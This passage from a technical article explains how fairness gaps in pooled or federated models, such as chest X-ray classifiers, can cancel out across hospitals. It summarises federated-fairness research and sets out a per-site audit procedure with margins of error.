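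This does not prove that the pooled network misses more disease in men at the NIH and in women elsewhere. Each of the three single-hospital patterns comes from a separately trained network, and a network trained on all the data might behave differently. The NIH pattern is also uncertain. The test set had only 37 images of patients over 80 labeled "no finding", and the authors think such small numbers may partly explain the result.

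### How gaps cancel out

Suppose a pooled model serves two hospitals, and each has 100 sick women and 100 sick men in the test set.

| | Sick women found | Sick men found |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Hospital B | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Both together | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |

On the combined data, the true positive rate is 80% for both sexes. But at hospital A the model misses disease three times as often in women as in men, and at hospital B the ratio is reversed.

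A comparison like the one in *CheXclusion* can make such a failure look like a success. Suppose each hospital had previously used its own model, with a gap of 10 points, and pooling then doubled the gap at both hospitals. The developer's table would nevertheless show a gap of 10 points for each single-hospital model and 0 for the pooled one.

In general, a group's TPR on the combined data is a weighted average of its rates at the separate hospitals,

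$$\text{TPR}_g = \sum_h w_{h\mid g}\,\text{TPR}_{g,h} ,$$

where $w_{h\mid g}$ is hospital $h$'s share of the sick patients in group $g$. If these shares are the same for women and men, the combined gap is a weighted average of the hospitals' gaps, and it can only vanish if some of them point in opposite directions. If the shares differ, the combined gap can vanish even though women do worse everywhere:

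| | Sick women found | Sick men found |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 160 of 200 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Hospital B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Both together | 210 of 300 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |

The model performs 10 points worse for women than for men at each hospital. This gap disappears when the hospitals' data are pooled because more of the sick women go to hospital A, where the model works better for everyone.

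A model can learn opposite biases from training data that look balanced. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 women and 1,000 men. At hospital A, 100 of the women and 300 of the men have the disease, and at hospital B the numbers are reversed. In the pool, half of the patients are women and 20% of each sex has the disease, so a developer who checks only the totals will see no problem. But a network that can recognise both the hospital and the patient's sex can learn to give lower scores to women at A and men at B, and so miss more disease in those groups.

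Balancing the pool by sex and disease would not help, because the sick women would still come mostly from B and the sick men mostly from A. The developer would have to balance by sex and disease within each hospital.

### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

*Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) shows how the disparity in combined data relates to the disparity at separate sites. In federated learning, several sites train one model without exchanging their data. Each site trains a copy on its own records, a central server averages the copies' parameters, and the process repeats. The paper's mathematics uses only the finished model's predictions, so it applies equally to pooled training.

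Let $Z$ be a person's group, $\hat Y$ the model's yes-or-no prediction and $S$ the site. Hamman and Dutta measure disparity by mutual information, which is the amount, in bits, that one variable reveals about another. The global disparity is

$$I(Z;\hat Y) = \sum_{z,\hat y} P(z,\hat y)\,\log_2\frac{P(z,\hat y)}{P(z)\,P(\hat y)} .$$

It is zero when the model says yes equally often to both groups in the combined data. The local disparity is the average of the same quantity over the sites, weighted by their size:

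$$I(Z;\hat Y\mid S) = \sum_s P(S=s)\; I(Z;\hat Y\mid S=s) .$$

They then divide both into parts that cannot be negative:

$$\text{global disparity} = \text{unique} + \text{redundant},$$
$$\text{local disparity} = \text{unique} + \text{masked}.$$

Unique disparity is a link between group and prediction that the site cannot account for, so it appears both overall and within sites. Redundant disparity arises when groups are unevenly spread across sites and the model makes positive predictions more often at some sites than at others. Masked disparity appears only when the prediction and the site are considered together.

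To calculate the unique part, they consider every imaginable joint distribution $Q$ that keeps two things as they are in the data: the link between group and prediction, and the link between group and site. The unique disparity is the lowest local disparity among these distributions,

$$\text{unique} = \min_Q I_Q(Z;\hat Y\mid S) ,$$

and subtracting it from the global and local disparities gives the redundant and masked parts.

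The paper illustrates each part with a model that decides on loans at two banks. The banks are the same size, and half of all applicants are women.

| Applicants | Loans go to | Global disparity | Local disparity | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half women at each bank | All men, no women | 1 bit | 1 bit | Unique |
| 90% women at bank 1, 90% men at bank 2 | Everyone at bank 2, no one at bank 1 | 0.53 bits | 0 | Redundant |
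| Half women at each bank | Men at bank 1, women at bank 2 | 0 | 1 bit | Masked |

These measures compare how often the model predicts disease in each group, regardless of whether it is right. That is a poor standard for diagnosis, where one group may really have more disease. Hamman and Dutta note that defining the same quantities separately for people with each true outcome turns them into measures of equalized odds. The TPR version uses only the sick patients. In the first hospital example above, the global disparity among sick patients is 0 and the local disparity is 0.047 bits, all of it masked. Those 0.047 bits correspond to a 20-point TPR gap at every hospital, so a disparity that looks negligible in bits can reflect a large gap.

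The example in which women do worse at both hospitals also counts as purely masked. Its global disparity is zero, so the unique and redundant parts must be zero too.

### When fairness at one level guarantees it at the other

If the model is fair at every site, the unique and masked parts are both zero, and any disparity in the combined data is redundant. Hamman and Dutta prove that redundant disparity cannot exceed $I(Z;S)$, which measures how much information a person's site gives about their group. If every site has the same mix of groups, $I(Z;S)$ is zero, so a model that is fair at every site is also fair overall.

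When the combined data show no disparity, the masked part can still be large, even with an equal mix of groups, as in the last loan example, where each bank has as many women as men. A consortium of hospitals that collected equal numbers of women and men at every site would still have to check whether disparities at different sites cancel out.

If there is no masked disparity, the local disparity cannot be larger than the global one. Masked disparity is absent, for example, when knowing a person's site adds no information about their group once the prediction is known. But even a low local disparity can hide a serious problem at a small site, because it is an average across sites, weighted by their size.

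The researchers tested the theory on US census data from 1994. They divided the people between two sites in different ways and trained federated models to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. They repeated the training with a penalty at each site for predicting the higher income more often for one sex. The table shows disparities in bits.

| How the sites differ | Local | Global | Local, with penalty | Global, with penalty |
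|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at random | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Women concentrated at one site | 0.001 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Sex and income linked in opposite ways | 0.176 | 0.032 | 0.094 | 0.042 |

The penalty worked well when the sites were alike. When women were concentrated at one site, it made both the local and global disparities worse. When the sites had opposite links between sex and income, it nearly halved the local disparity but increased the global one. A hospital that corrects its own copy of a shared model may therefore make the combined result less fair.

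They also varied how strongly the two sites' links opposed each other. The local disparity rose from 0.040 to 0.164 bits between the weakest and strongest of five settings, while the global disparity fell from 0.037 to 0.015. Anyone who looked only at the combined data would have judged the model from the strongest setting the fairest. However, these divisions are artificial. The most extreme one put high-earning men and low-earning women at one site and everyone else at the other, and real hospitals are unlikely to differ that much.

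### Gaps at each site after joint training

Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, studied the effect of pooling within sites on real data. They used recent census data from 51 places, including the US states and Puerto Rico, with 1,000 people for training and 2,000 for testing at each. They compared separate models for each site, one model trained on the pooled data, and one federated model, and tested them on each site's own people. They also divided the CelebA photographs at random among several sites.

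The table shows the gap within each site, averaged over all sites. The gap is the largest difference between groups in either the true-positive or the false-positive rate.

| Prediction and groups | Separate models | Pooled model | Federated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Public health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
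| Public health coverage, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Age in photographs, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

Pooling narrowed the average gap within sites in five of the seven cases. It made almost no difference for the photographs, and it widened the gap between the sexes for income prediction, though only by about as much as the pooled model's results varied between training runs. This is more direct evidence for pooling than *CheXclusion* offers, because the gaps shrank among the sites' own people. But the pooled census model was trained on data from 51 times as many people as each separate model. A hospital that already has 100,000 X-rays has much less to gain from more data.

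The federated model had larger gaps than the pooled one for income and for the photographs, though both were trained on the same data. Sites whose own models were very biased tended to get a fairer model by joining, while sites with little bias tended to get a less fair one. This pattern follows partly from the definition of benefit, which Chang and Shokri calculate as the gap of a site's own model minus the gap of the shared model.

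Better evidence that bias spreads between sites comes from leaving one site's contribution out of the averaging, which showed how that site had affected the others. The more biased sites tended to widen other sites' gaps. In income prediction, the bias depended heavily on the 104 parameters attached to the input for sex. Dividing those parameters by ten reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.050 and accuracy from 78.5% to 77.9%. This correction would not work for an X-ray network, which has no separate input for sex.

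An average over sites can also mislead. Li, Wu and colleagues (*FairFML*, 2024) predicted which of 7,425 North American patients would recover well after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. They simulated four sites with different ethnic mixes and compared models trained at each site with one trained on all four. The table shows the gap between women and men, measured as in the census experiment.

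| | Site's own model | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 0.078 | 0.093 |
| Site 2 | 0.078 | 0.086 |
| Site 3 | 0.308 | 0.220 |
| Site 4 | 0.075 | 0.095 |
| Average | 0.135 | 0.123 |

The average gap shrank only because of site 3. At the other three sites, the pooled model had the larger gap. When the researchers formed the four sites by age instead, the pooled model's gap was larger at two and the same at the other two.

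The differences are too small to show that pooling did harm. Site 3 had about 560 test patients, only about 60 of whom recovered well, and the paper gives no margins of error. A fairness penalty during federated training had a larger effect. It reduced the average gap across the first four sites to 0.066 or 0.044, depending on how the server combined the models, and lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

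One apparent case of opposite gaps comes from medical imaging. In *FairFedMed*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) divided 16,681 patients of a Boston eye hospital into three simulated sites and trained federated models to detect glaucoma from retinal images. With one method, the AUC at one site was 0.67 for Hispanic patients and 0.74 for others, while at another site it was 0.84 and 0.72.

This looks like masked disparity, but chance could easily explain it. Hispanic patients are under 4% of the dataset, so each site's test set had only about 40 of them on average. All the patients came from the same hospital, so differences between hospitals' scanners or labels cannot have caused the reversal.

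Methods designed to make a model fair overall do not reliably make it fair within each dataset, and vice versa. *LoGoFair* (2025) makes this point for sites whose data differ, and *FedFACT* (2025) describes an unavoidable trade-off between overall and within-site fairness when the mix of groups varies across sites.

One alternative is to stop forcing a single model on everyone. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Friends in Unexpected Places*, train several shared models and let each site $i$ join the one that suits it best,

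$$c(i) = \arg\min_k\; \gamma\, F_i(\Theta_k) + (1-\gamma)\,\Psi_i(\Theta_k) ,$$

where $F_i$ is the loss of model $\Theta_k$ on the site's own data, $\Psi_i$ is its gap between groups there, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. On census data, choosing by the gap alone made the models about as fair at each site as methods with explicit fairness corrections, and sometimes fairer. The drawback is that each model learns from fewer sites. A small hospital would also be choosing on the basis of a gap that it cannot measure precisely.

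### Auditing a pooled model within each dataset

*CheXclusion* compared groups of patients but did not separate the pooled results by hospital. Zech and colleagues and Compton and colleagues compared hospitals but not women with men or young with old. To find masked disparity in a pooled X-ray model, an auditor has to do both at once, much as Chang and Shokri did with census data:

1. Choose labels that every dataset has and that mean the same in each. "No finding" would need particular care, because the NIH list of diseases differs from the others.
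2. Set aside test patients from every dataset, and make sure that none of them appear in the training data of any model in the comparison.
3. Run the pooled model on each dataset separately, with the same threshold for a given disease everywhere. Record the true-positive and false-positive rates for each group, along with the number of patients behind them.
4. Run each single-dataset model on the same patients. For this comparison, set both models' thresholds to give the same overall false-positive rate in that dataset, so that a more cautious threshold does not look like a fairer model.
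5. Report each gap with its direction, such as women's rate minus men's. Averages of absolute gaps, like those in *CheXclusion*, do not show whether the hospitals' gaps point in opposite directions.

Comparing the pooled model with single-dataset models shows whether pooling itself reduced the disparity. The auditor should look at each group's rates as well as the difference between groups, to rule out levelling down. The AUC within each group and hospital can help show whether a remaining gap comes from the threshold.

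Splitting the test data this finely leaves few patients in some groups. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for the gap between two groups with true-positive rates of 70% and 90%.

| Sick patients in each group | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|
| 25 | 21 points either way |
| 100 | 11 points |
| 400 | 5 points |
| 1,600 | 3 points |

If a hospital has only 25 sick women and 25 sick men, even a 20-point gap between them could be due to chance. The auditor should report such a result as inconclusive, not as evidence of fairness. When patients have several images each, the calculation should resample patients instead of images, because images of the same person are not independent. It should also include several training runs, because a network's results change with its random starting point.

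Making many comparisons will produce some false alarms. Eight labels in three datasets give 24 comparisons between the sexes, and about one would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the model were perfectly fair. Choosing the most important comparisons in advance reduces this problem, as does checking a surprising result on new patients.

Data for part of such an audit already exist. *FairFedMed* includes 10,000 images each from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which Li and colleagues selected so that 40.5% of the patients from each hospital have the disease. Because the rates are equal, knowing the hospital alone does not help a network predict disease. The rates may still differ between women and men within each hospital, so an auditor would need to check them.
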